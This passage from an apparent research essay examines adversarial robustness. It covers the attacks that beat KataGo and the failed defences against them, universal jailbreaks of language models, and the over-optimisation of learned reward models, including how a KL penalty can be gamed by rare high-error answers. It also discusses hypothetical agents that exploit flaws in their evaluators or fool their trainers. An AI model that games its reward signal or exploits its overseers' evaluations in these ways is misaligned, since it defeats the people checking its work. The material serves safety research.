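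Newer work also finds that the choice of optimisation method matters in adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attacker finds. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares four methods and reports that Muon, a recent one, improves robustness much more than AdamW, a version of Adam, and is competitive with SGD. For linear models, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the adversarial loss tends towards the direction with the largest robust margin, the margin left after the attacker's change.

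This counts against the strong claim that gradient descent itself produces the flaws, because in these settings people can get a robust network from it by changing the labels, the neurons or the loss. The evidence fits the moderate claim better, since ordinary training produced fragile networks until someone understood the problem well enough to change the set-up. The improvements on real images also fall far short of security. In Ma and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, networks trained with SGD averaged at best 78% accuracy under perturbation, so they still got more than one image in five wrong.

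### Data, size and computation

The flaws may come from the training data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models rely on "non-robust features", which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes as patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but don't survive small changes. If such patterns are useful, any method that maximises average accuracy will tend to use them, so replacing gradient descent while keeping the same objective wouldn't help. The 2026 paper tests this idea on artificial data in which the researchers chose beforehand which features were robust. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the non-robust features.

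This explanation is compatible with the theorems, but it can't be complete. In the clustered data, each feature is robust by itself, and the network becomes fragile because it adds them together. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks similarly combine many meaningful local features into one that predicts well but isn't robust.

A related explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then alter one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that share its neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial inputs and raises the possibility that it is the main one. It also notes that no explanation is widely accepted after nearly a decade of research. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage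 Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary for it. It traces the overlaps to correlations in the input data, which constrain how a network can arrange its features. Any training method that had to fit as many features into the same space would face some of the same interference.

The network may also be too small to be robust. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, so when the constant is small, small changes have small effects. According to Frei and colleagues' summary, Bubeck and Sellke proved, under certain assumptions, that a network with too few parameters can't both fit its training data exactly and keep this constant small. So some networks are fragile because no setting of their parameters is robust and fits the data exactly,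 which means no optimiser could find one. Adding parameters isn't enough to ensure robustness, though, because Frei and colleagues' theorem holds at any width, including widths at which robust networks certainly exist.

The remaining possible explanation is that robust classifiers take too much computation to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argued that for some tasks a robust classifier may exist although no efficient method can find it. On such tasks, a replacement for gradient descent would do no better unless it used an infeasible amount of computation. Computation is not the obstacle in the clustered data, because Vardi and colleagues can construct their robust network directly from the training examples, and Li and colleagues' gradient descent finds one when it has detailed labels. Nobody has shown whether real tasks are more like the clustered data or the tasks that Bubeck, Price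 and Razenshteyn described. This matters for MIRI's project because a search for new foundations makes sense only if robust systems are feasible to find.

### Hand-designed optimisers are fragile too

If learning caused these flaws, algorithms that people designed mathematically and never trained should be safer. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked and colleagues, 2025) tested several such algorithms, which engineers use to process signals and images. Each starts from a guess and improves it step by step to minimise the value of a formula its designers chose.

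In one test, the algorithm had to recover a list of 1,500 numbers, all but five of them zero, from 256 measurements. It looked for a list that matched the measurements while penalising non-zero entries. Sofer and colleagues changed each measurement by at most 0.025, when a typical measurement was about 1 in size, and the algorithm settled on a substantially different list. A second algorithm separated faces from their expressions in photographs, and barely visible changes to the photographs made it blur the eyes and mouth. A third controlled how a radio transmitter directs its signal. Ordinary jamming would have needed to raise the noise power by more than 50% to reduce the data rate as much as one of the attacks did.

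The algorithms minimise a formula that includes the input, so changing the input changes which answer is best. For example, if a sensor reports one hundredth of the quantity an engineer wants to know, the engineer has to multiply the reading by 100, which turns an error of 0.1 in the reading into an error of 10 in the answer. Any method that solves this problem exactly will have the same weakness, so the algorithms did not malfunction in the usual sense.

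Ordinary training can make an algorithm more or less sensitive to attack. When Sofer and colleagues fixed an algorithm called ISTA at five steps and tuned its settings on data, the tuned version was more sensitive than the original. Another algorithm, ADMM, became less sensitive when they tuned it the same way with six steps. Adversarial training made both tuned versions more robust, though they performed slightly worse on unaltered inputs.

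These results count against the premise that a different basis for optimisation would remove the flaws. Soares wanted transparent foundations, and the designers of these algorithms know what every step does and why, but the algorithms still aren't secure. Transparency did help Sofer and colleagues trace each failure to a change in the formula and, for two families of algorithm, derive an upper limit on how much a change in the input can affect the output. A useful limit of this kind is much harder to derive for a large trained network.

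The comparison is imperfect because an algorithm that reconstructs a signal has to rely on its measurements, while an AI system needn't rely on any single input. There may be no robust way to determine 1,500 numbers from 256 measurements. People still recognise what a slightly altered photograph shows, which suggests that much of the fragility of image classifiers is avoidable.

### What about language models and larger changes?

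None of the theorems covers a large language model. Those on gradient descent's preference for fragile networks concern two-layer classifiers and simple artificial data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gets somewhat closer because language models are also transformers, but it studies a simplified linear kind. For one of its main results about training, it fixes all but one matrix in a two-layer model and proves, under further assumptions, that gradient flow on an adversarial loss leads to the most robust classifier possible. This is encouraging for that model, but it is little evidence about a system with billions of parameters that learned from text.

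The theorems also limit the attacker to small changes, measured as a distance. This makes sense for images, where a change too small to see shouldn't affect the label. But a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, and an attacker can rewrite all of it, add pages of text or spread a request over a long conversation. The new prompt may be far from the old one and may have a different correct answer. A network that withstood every change of length √d could still fail on such an input.

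The same is true when a system's own search supplies the inputs. When a planner compares a million plans, the one it scores highest may be unlike any in its training data. These theorems do not predict what the model will do so far from its data, or how hard it would be for an opponent to find an input on which it fails.

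## Do superhuman trained systems withstand a determined opponent?

The board game Go is a good test of whether a very capable system still has flaws that an opponent can find, because games against strong players show how skilled a program is, and a failure is a lost game. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

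Go should also be easier to defend than most tasks AI systems perform. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives two reasons. An attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well does not seem to fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit, whereas an image classifier may have to give up some accuracy on ordinary images to become robust.

### How KataGo picks a move

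KataGo was the strongest Go program with public code when researchers began attacking it. It combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability of being played and estimates who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

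average estimate after the move + α × probability of the move × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n is the number of those that follow the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but that the search has explored little. At the opponent's turns, the search favours low estimates instead of high ones. After the search, KataGo tends to play the move it explored most. "Visits" measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions explored before each move.

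KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will rank highest and who will win. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and a better network makes the search stronger.

Self-play looks like a good way to produce a secure player, because the program always faces an opponent trying to beat it. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

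### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained new networks solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It started as a small network with random parameters and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search as its win rate rose.

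The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo in that setting at about the level of a weak professional. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

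Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got a completely different attack, which they call the cyclic attack. The new attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

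The cyclic attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

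Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later lowered the figure to 10% because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more computation. A version of the attacker trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo had already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The attacker is a poor Go player by ordinary standards. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it playing as either colour. In more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, it ranked at about beginner level. It beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, by exploiting a specific weakness rather than through greater skill.

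People can exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. Another of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

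The trained attacker was less effective against other programs. With no further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker also still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Human players have since used the cyclic attack against both programs, as well as against FineArt and Sai.

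### Why more search helped only in part

A program would never make a mistake if it could search every line to the end, but with limited search it relies on its network to choose which lines to examine. Suppose the network gives the move that saves the ring a probability of only 0.001 and estimates that it is 0.1 worse than the network's top move. If α is 1, the formula above doesn't select the saving move until the search has made about 12,000 visits. A trap that depends on several such moves in a row requires far more visits.

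Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But when the attacker was trained against deeper search, the average number of moves from KataGo's last chance to the capture of the ring rose from 6.4 to 8.4, so KataGo had to search further ahead to see the danger. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five with a billion.

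The attacker's falling win rates at higher visits probably overstate how much search protects KataGo. The attacker normally predicted KataGo's replies without simulating its search, so the predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. When Wang and colleagues let an older, weaker version of the attacker simulate that search, it won every game in the test. But the simulation takes an extreme amount of compute at high visits, so search does increase the compute an attack needs, even where it doesn't remove the flaw.

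### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

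Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks. One new attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Another used a new form of the cyclic attack. The developers added positions from both to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the first attacker's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% and the second's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker that won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits. It started from an existing attacker and needed 293 more days of computing on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's network.

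For their own defence, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% of them against the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker to beat the repaired version. Each repair worked well against the attacker that prompted it, provided KataGo did some searching. After the ninth repair, they trained the attacker once more and trained two others that had played no part in the earlier rounds.

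KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing this network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer won two out of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it plays at a superhuman level with 65,536 visits.

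The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
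| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, continued from the nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, continued from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, first new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
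| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, second new attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the defences failed, but they did make attacks harder. The two new attackers that did so well against the nine-round defence at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. The 467% for the transformer looks high mainly because the transformer had so little training. Tseng and colleagues trained the original cyclic attacker for another 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 they had used to train the transformer.

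Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, and most of the compute goes into finding enough attacks to train on. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original version won 66% of games against the repaired one at 4,096 visits each, although both were still clearly superhuman.

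Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it completely, and they suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate those attacks. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Encryption counts as secure by this same standard, which is weaker than complete protection. Neither team showed that its approach would work.

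The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test the stronger networks with a larger design that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results don't establish whether current versions have the same weakness. They do mention another group's program, combining convolutional and transformer parts, that was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

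### Is gradient descent to blame?

These results are good evidence that powerful optimisers find flaws that ordinary use and testing miss. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

High average skill didn't make these programs secure either. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer and a small convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger during training. Perhaps a program has to be fairly good at Go before it will build the large surrounding groups that the attack needs.

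It is less clear that gradient descent itself is at fault. In the passing attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The attacker's network, trained in much the same way, judged the same games almost perfectly. This is probably because the attacker had seen such positions in training and KataGo hadn't. KataGo trained only by playing itself, so neither side had learned to exploit the mistake, and the training data did not correct it.

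The repaired networks had trained on many examples of the cyclic attack, so missing data doesn't fully explain why it works. Each network learned to handle the versions it had trained on but failed against slightly different ones. A person who can defend against one version can defend against nearly all of them, because the solution is almost always to capture the small group inside the ring. The networks seem to have learned special cases instead of this general rule.

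The transformer failed too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. That leaves self-play or deep learning more generally, and Tseng and colleagues lean towards self-play. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Developers could combine such methods with gradient descent. The Go results support the claim that ordinary training and simple patches leave exploitable flaws, but they don't show that every form of gradient descent will.

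### How far do the Go results carry over?

The attackers in these experiments had large advantages. They trained against a frozen copy of the program, and the original cyclic attacker played about a million games. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers could limit queries, watch for repeated probing and change the system while the attack was still developing. Tseng and colleagues propose defences of this kind but didn't test them.

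Still, the attacker needed the frozen copy to find the weakness but not to exploit it. The expert who beat the bot on the Go server had no access to its network and had never trained against it. An attacker could similarly find flaws in a public system and use them against a private one that shares them.

Go also gives the attacker a very clear goal, because it is a zero-sum game and every loss for KataGo is a win for the attacker, however badly the attacker plays otherwise. In most uses of AI, no one gains from every mistake, and many mistakes are harmless. But an attacker who can gain from a system's mistakes usually has far more options than the legal moves of a board game. Tseng and colleagues expect security to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings for this sort of reason. Their prediction is reasonable, though experiments in Go can't confirm it.

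The experiments are also better evidence about outside attackers than about threats from within, because no part of KataGo was optimising for its defeat. KataGo's own search did contribute to its losses by choosing moves that its network wrongly rated as winning, much as a search can exploit errors in an over-optimised reward model. But an opponent first had to set up the positions where this happened.

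### The position of language models

Language models have become harder to attack, but as of late 2025 none that the UK government's testers had examined was secure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, records "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute tested. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes an increase from about ten minutes to seven hours for some models. Seven hours may discourage a casual attacker, but it is little work for a determined one, and jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful content could still take only ten minutes. Davies credits the gains to developers' work on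 safeguards, because more capable models were barely more resistant, with differences in capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation. Greater strength didn't protect KataGo in Go either.

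## Will a system's own search exploit what it has learned to value?

KataGo needed an opponent to lead it into the positions it misjudged, but some alignment researchers think a powerful planner would fail even without one. They argue that if it searches for the plan that scores highest on a learned objective, it is also searching for plans whose scores are too high. Others reply that this describes a badly designed agent, and that an agent with sensible values would have no reason to look for its own mistakes.

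### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose a learned objective scores each plan at its true value plus an error. The plan with the highest score usually has both a high true value and an error that raises its score, so a planner that picks it will tend to pick an overrated plan, even if the errors average zero across all plans. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

The damage from exploiting errors in a learned objective depends on how large the largest errors are. In a mild case, each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winner's score is error. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 but is worth only about 2.3, while the best plan by true value would be worth about 3.2. With a million plans, the winner is worth about 3.4, so more search still helps.

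In the worse case, huge errors are rare but have no limit. Suppose one plan in 100 has an error above 10, one in 10,000 above 100, and one in a million above 1,000. Statisticians call errors like these heavy-tailed. The winner among a million plans will typically have an error of around 1,000, while hardly any plan is worth more than 5. Which plan wins therefore depends almost entirely on the error, so the winner is on average no better than a plan picked at random.

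### Diamonds and Liemonds

The usual example is an AI trained to make diamonds. Its learned objective gives equally high scores to plans that produce diamonds and plans that produce "Liemonds", which are cheap fakes. No Liemonds came up in training, so nothing corrected the error.

Now suppose the AI has the resources to make either ten diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds. A planner that compares both plans will score the Liemonds a thousand times as high and start making them. The plan is excellent by the AI's own objective, so only the people who wanted diamonds would call it a mistake.

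The argument applies most directly to systems like KataGo, which combine a network that scores situations with a search through possible actions. A language model that only predicts text doesn't search for high-scoring plans, so its weak points matter mainly when a user looks for them. But the argument also applies when developers generate many answers and keep the one a learned objective scores highest, or when they train the model to produce high-scoring answers.

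### Would an agent look for its own mistakes?

Critics of the argument distinguish between using a score to choose between options and trying to maximise the score itself. Someone choosing between three holidays may pick the one that sounds most fun, but they want to enjoy the holiday. If they only wanted the plan that their own judgement rated highest, they could pay an advertiser to write the most irresistible brochure possible, but most people can see that this would be a bad way to choose a holiday.

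The critics make the same point with two imaginary children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike while they are young. As they get cleverer, the second has more and more reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement, while the first has no use for them. The critics think an AI trained to maximise an evaluation of its plans is like the second child, so its trainers should expect it to exploit flaws in that evaluation.

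The better kind of agent would have values that influence what it thinks about as well as what it does. In training, thinking about diamonds led to diamonds and so to reward, which strengthened the habit of thinking about diamonds. The agent never got reward for thinking about loopholes in its concept of a diamond. So after training, it would study geology or ask jewellers how people make diamonds. Making Liemonds takes different steps, so the agent wouldn't do it by accident while making diamonds.

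A sufficiently reflective agent that values diamonds could also predict that searching for the plan that most excites it would turn up tricks, and that falling for one would mean fewer diamonds. So its existing values would lead it to avoid that kind of search. The critics compare this to a person who refuses to read a book that a genie has written to be as convincing as possible.

If this is right, the agent's values don't have to be correct for every plan. For example, one person may love pink diamonds and another white ones, but both will end up with diamonds. The critics accept that a planner that scored every possible plan and chose the highest-scoring one would need an objective without exploitable errors. They don't think anyone could build such an objective, so they conclude that nobody should build such a planner. A design in which one part searches for plans that fool another also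 violates Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle.

The critics are right that an agent won't necessarily find an overrated plan just because one exists. Much depends on how it comes up with plans. If it generates a Liemond plan once in a million tries and compares five plans before acting, it has about a five in a million chance of considering one. An agent that makes a million such decisions would still consider about five Liemond plans on average, but this is far safer than comparing a million plans for every decision. Quantilisers, which choose at random among the better plans from a trusted source, use the same idea to put a formal bound on the risk.

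### New situations and accidental selection

Reflection protects the agent only against mistakes it would recognise. An agent that sees no difference between Liemonds and diamonds would regard an easy way of making Liemonds as a breakthrough in diamond production. The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose the agent finds a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the crystal, and has to decide how impure a crystal can be and still count as a diamond. A loose definition would save its factories a great deal of energy, and the agent can check that definition only against the concept it learned in training.

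The critics answer that the agent would look up information in the world as well as rely on its memory. If it looked up how people make diamonds, it would mostly find information about real ones. This is plausible for diamonds, which have a precise chemical definition. It is less reassuring for something like "a helpful answer", because the agent can't check a reference book to find out what counts as one.

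An agent that can solve new problems will also reach situations that its training didn't cover. One that can make money by opening a restaurant or a print shop can probably also think of printing counterfeit money. People also apply their values to new situations. A person who wants to save lives may decide that scanning people's brains into a computer simulation would count, even though they never encountered anything like it while learning to care about others. The scans would satisfy that person's concern for others without passing on genes, which is the outcome evolution selected for.

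Training can also select for exploiting errors, even if the agent never intends to. In a common set-up, one network scores outcomes and a second learns to propose actions that score well. If the scoring network overrates blue diamonds, training pushes the second network slightly more towards blue whenever a blue diamond appears. If the trained agent is then given blue paint, it may start painting diamonds. It doesn't need to examine the scoring network to do this, because training has already passed on the bias.

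The essay *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that a "helper" model, which developers use to train or check a main system, is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the signal that the main system is optimised for. The risk is lower if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, for example when the helper only inspects the system for hidden optimisers.

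Training can also give the agent the wrong values. If the agent shows its trainers a picture of diamonds and they mistake it for real diamonds, they will reward it. It may then come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its intelligence, without ever deceiving itself. So the critics' preferred agent avoids searching for flaws in its own judgement, but people still have to give it the right values, and their judgements can be wrong. Like Shah in his exchange with Bensinger, the critics want to avoid creating an adversary at all. They have sketched how training might do this in the diamond case, but they call the sketch speculative.

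So the disagreement is about how widely a capable agent searches, and whether its habits of thought lead it towards its objective's errors or away from them. Nobody has measured this in an agent like the one the critics describe, but researchers have measured what happens when people optimise language models against learned objectives.

### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements. The learned objective in its experiments is a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Measuring how optimising against a reward model affects true quality would require a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward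 models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

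To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from where it started:

KL = average of log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The average is over the optimised model's answers, and the logarithm is natural. For example, if the model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

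With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score, measured relative to the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. In both formulas the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, even as optimisation for the proxy score continues. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

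For best-of-n sampling, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at the peak and so four times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the formula predicts answers worse than the unoptimised model's.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n sampling is therefore fairly slow to over-optimise, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. But when Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

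For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling aren't directly comparable by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. It also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n sampling.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls instead of levelling off mainly because optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to prefer length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants, which is a small-scale version of the Liemond problem. Errors like those in the mild bell-curve case would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it.

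The best-of-n results support the planner argument, because the procedure has no intentions. It only ranked answers by a learned objective, and that was enough to make it eventually favour worse answers, as measured by the gold score. Gao and colleagues' candidates came from an ordinary model, which casts doubt on the critics' suggestion that picking from a good source of candidates would be fairly safe. The critics' example was generating 10,000 images with a model trained on faces and keeping the five that a fallible face detector rated highest. They bet that these would still show faces, and they may well be right about that case.

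Other results are more encouraging. Moderate optimisation improved answers, and larger proxies had a smaller β, so the harmful part of the formula shrank. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. Replacing a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores or the divergence at which the gold score peaked. So the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

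Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of repeatedly collecting fresh judgements and retraining the proxy. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, k rounds raise the final gold score by βd log k. Under these assumptions, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. The critics expect a capable agent to keep updating its values as it learns, and this calculation suggests that doing so could help a great deal if the new judgements are good. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must break down for large enough k.

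The experiments leave out two important problems. They use the gold model in place of people's judgements, so they don't measure what happens when those judgements fail to reflect what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues think that a more capable system might do so, and that their formulas might then fail.

Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts on the answers replace the gold score. Penalising long answers didn't stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

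The reinforcement learning results are less decisive than the best-of-n results in the dispute over planners. They show that training against a flawed objective can produce a flawed model, which both sides expect, but not whether the trained model itself searches for high scores.

### How far can more data push the peak?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of answers, and any one answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. However cleverly a system uses the comparisons, its average gain in true quality is at most

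σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence it is allowed. The limit from the data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so at best the system can pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

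This limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons can support a divergence of about 8.7, and 30 million can support only 13.3. Doubling the gain that 300,000 comparisons allow would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of answers n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 80.3% for one based on the square root of M. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

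These results weaken the hope that collecting enough human judgements will make hard optimisation safe. They probably also understate the difficulty, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each peak. A developer with only a proxy would see the proxy score keep rising and wouldn't know when to stop.

But their proof gives the critics some support. It uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality, given all the information in the comparisons. An unfamiliar answer gets an average score, so the search gains nothing by choosing it. With this proxy, the expected true quality always equals the expected score, so searching harder eventually stops helping but never does harm. An agent that properly discounted its opinion of unfamiliar plans would be protected in the same way. But this works only if its assumptions about the world are correct, and the proxies in Gao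 and colleagues' experiments evidently did not meet this condition.

### Why a penalty on divergence can fail

Developers often limit over-optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the details of the training.

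With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose the errors in answers follow the worse case above, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The original model then gives an answer with an error above a million once in 10¹² tries. If the optimised model gives such an answer once in 1,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02, because its behaviour so rarely differs. If it instead gives answers with errors above a trillion once in a million tries, the average score rises by at least a million, and the divergence falls to about 0.00004.

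The gain in score will therefore outweigh any fixed penalty on divergence. The developers see an enormous improvement, but the true quality of the answers has hardly changed, since at least 99.9% of them are the same as before. If the rare answers are harmful, a widely used system will produce many of them.

This trick doesn't work if the errors follow a bell curve. Answers more than 10 standard deviations above average are then so rare that using them to raise the average score by one standard deviation requires a divergence of about 5. Making all the answers slightly better achieves the same increase with a divergence of 0.5, so the penalty favours broad improvement.

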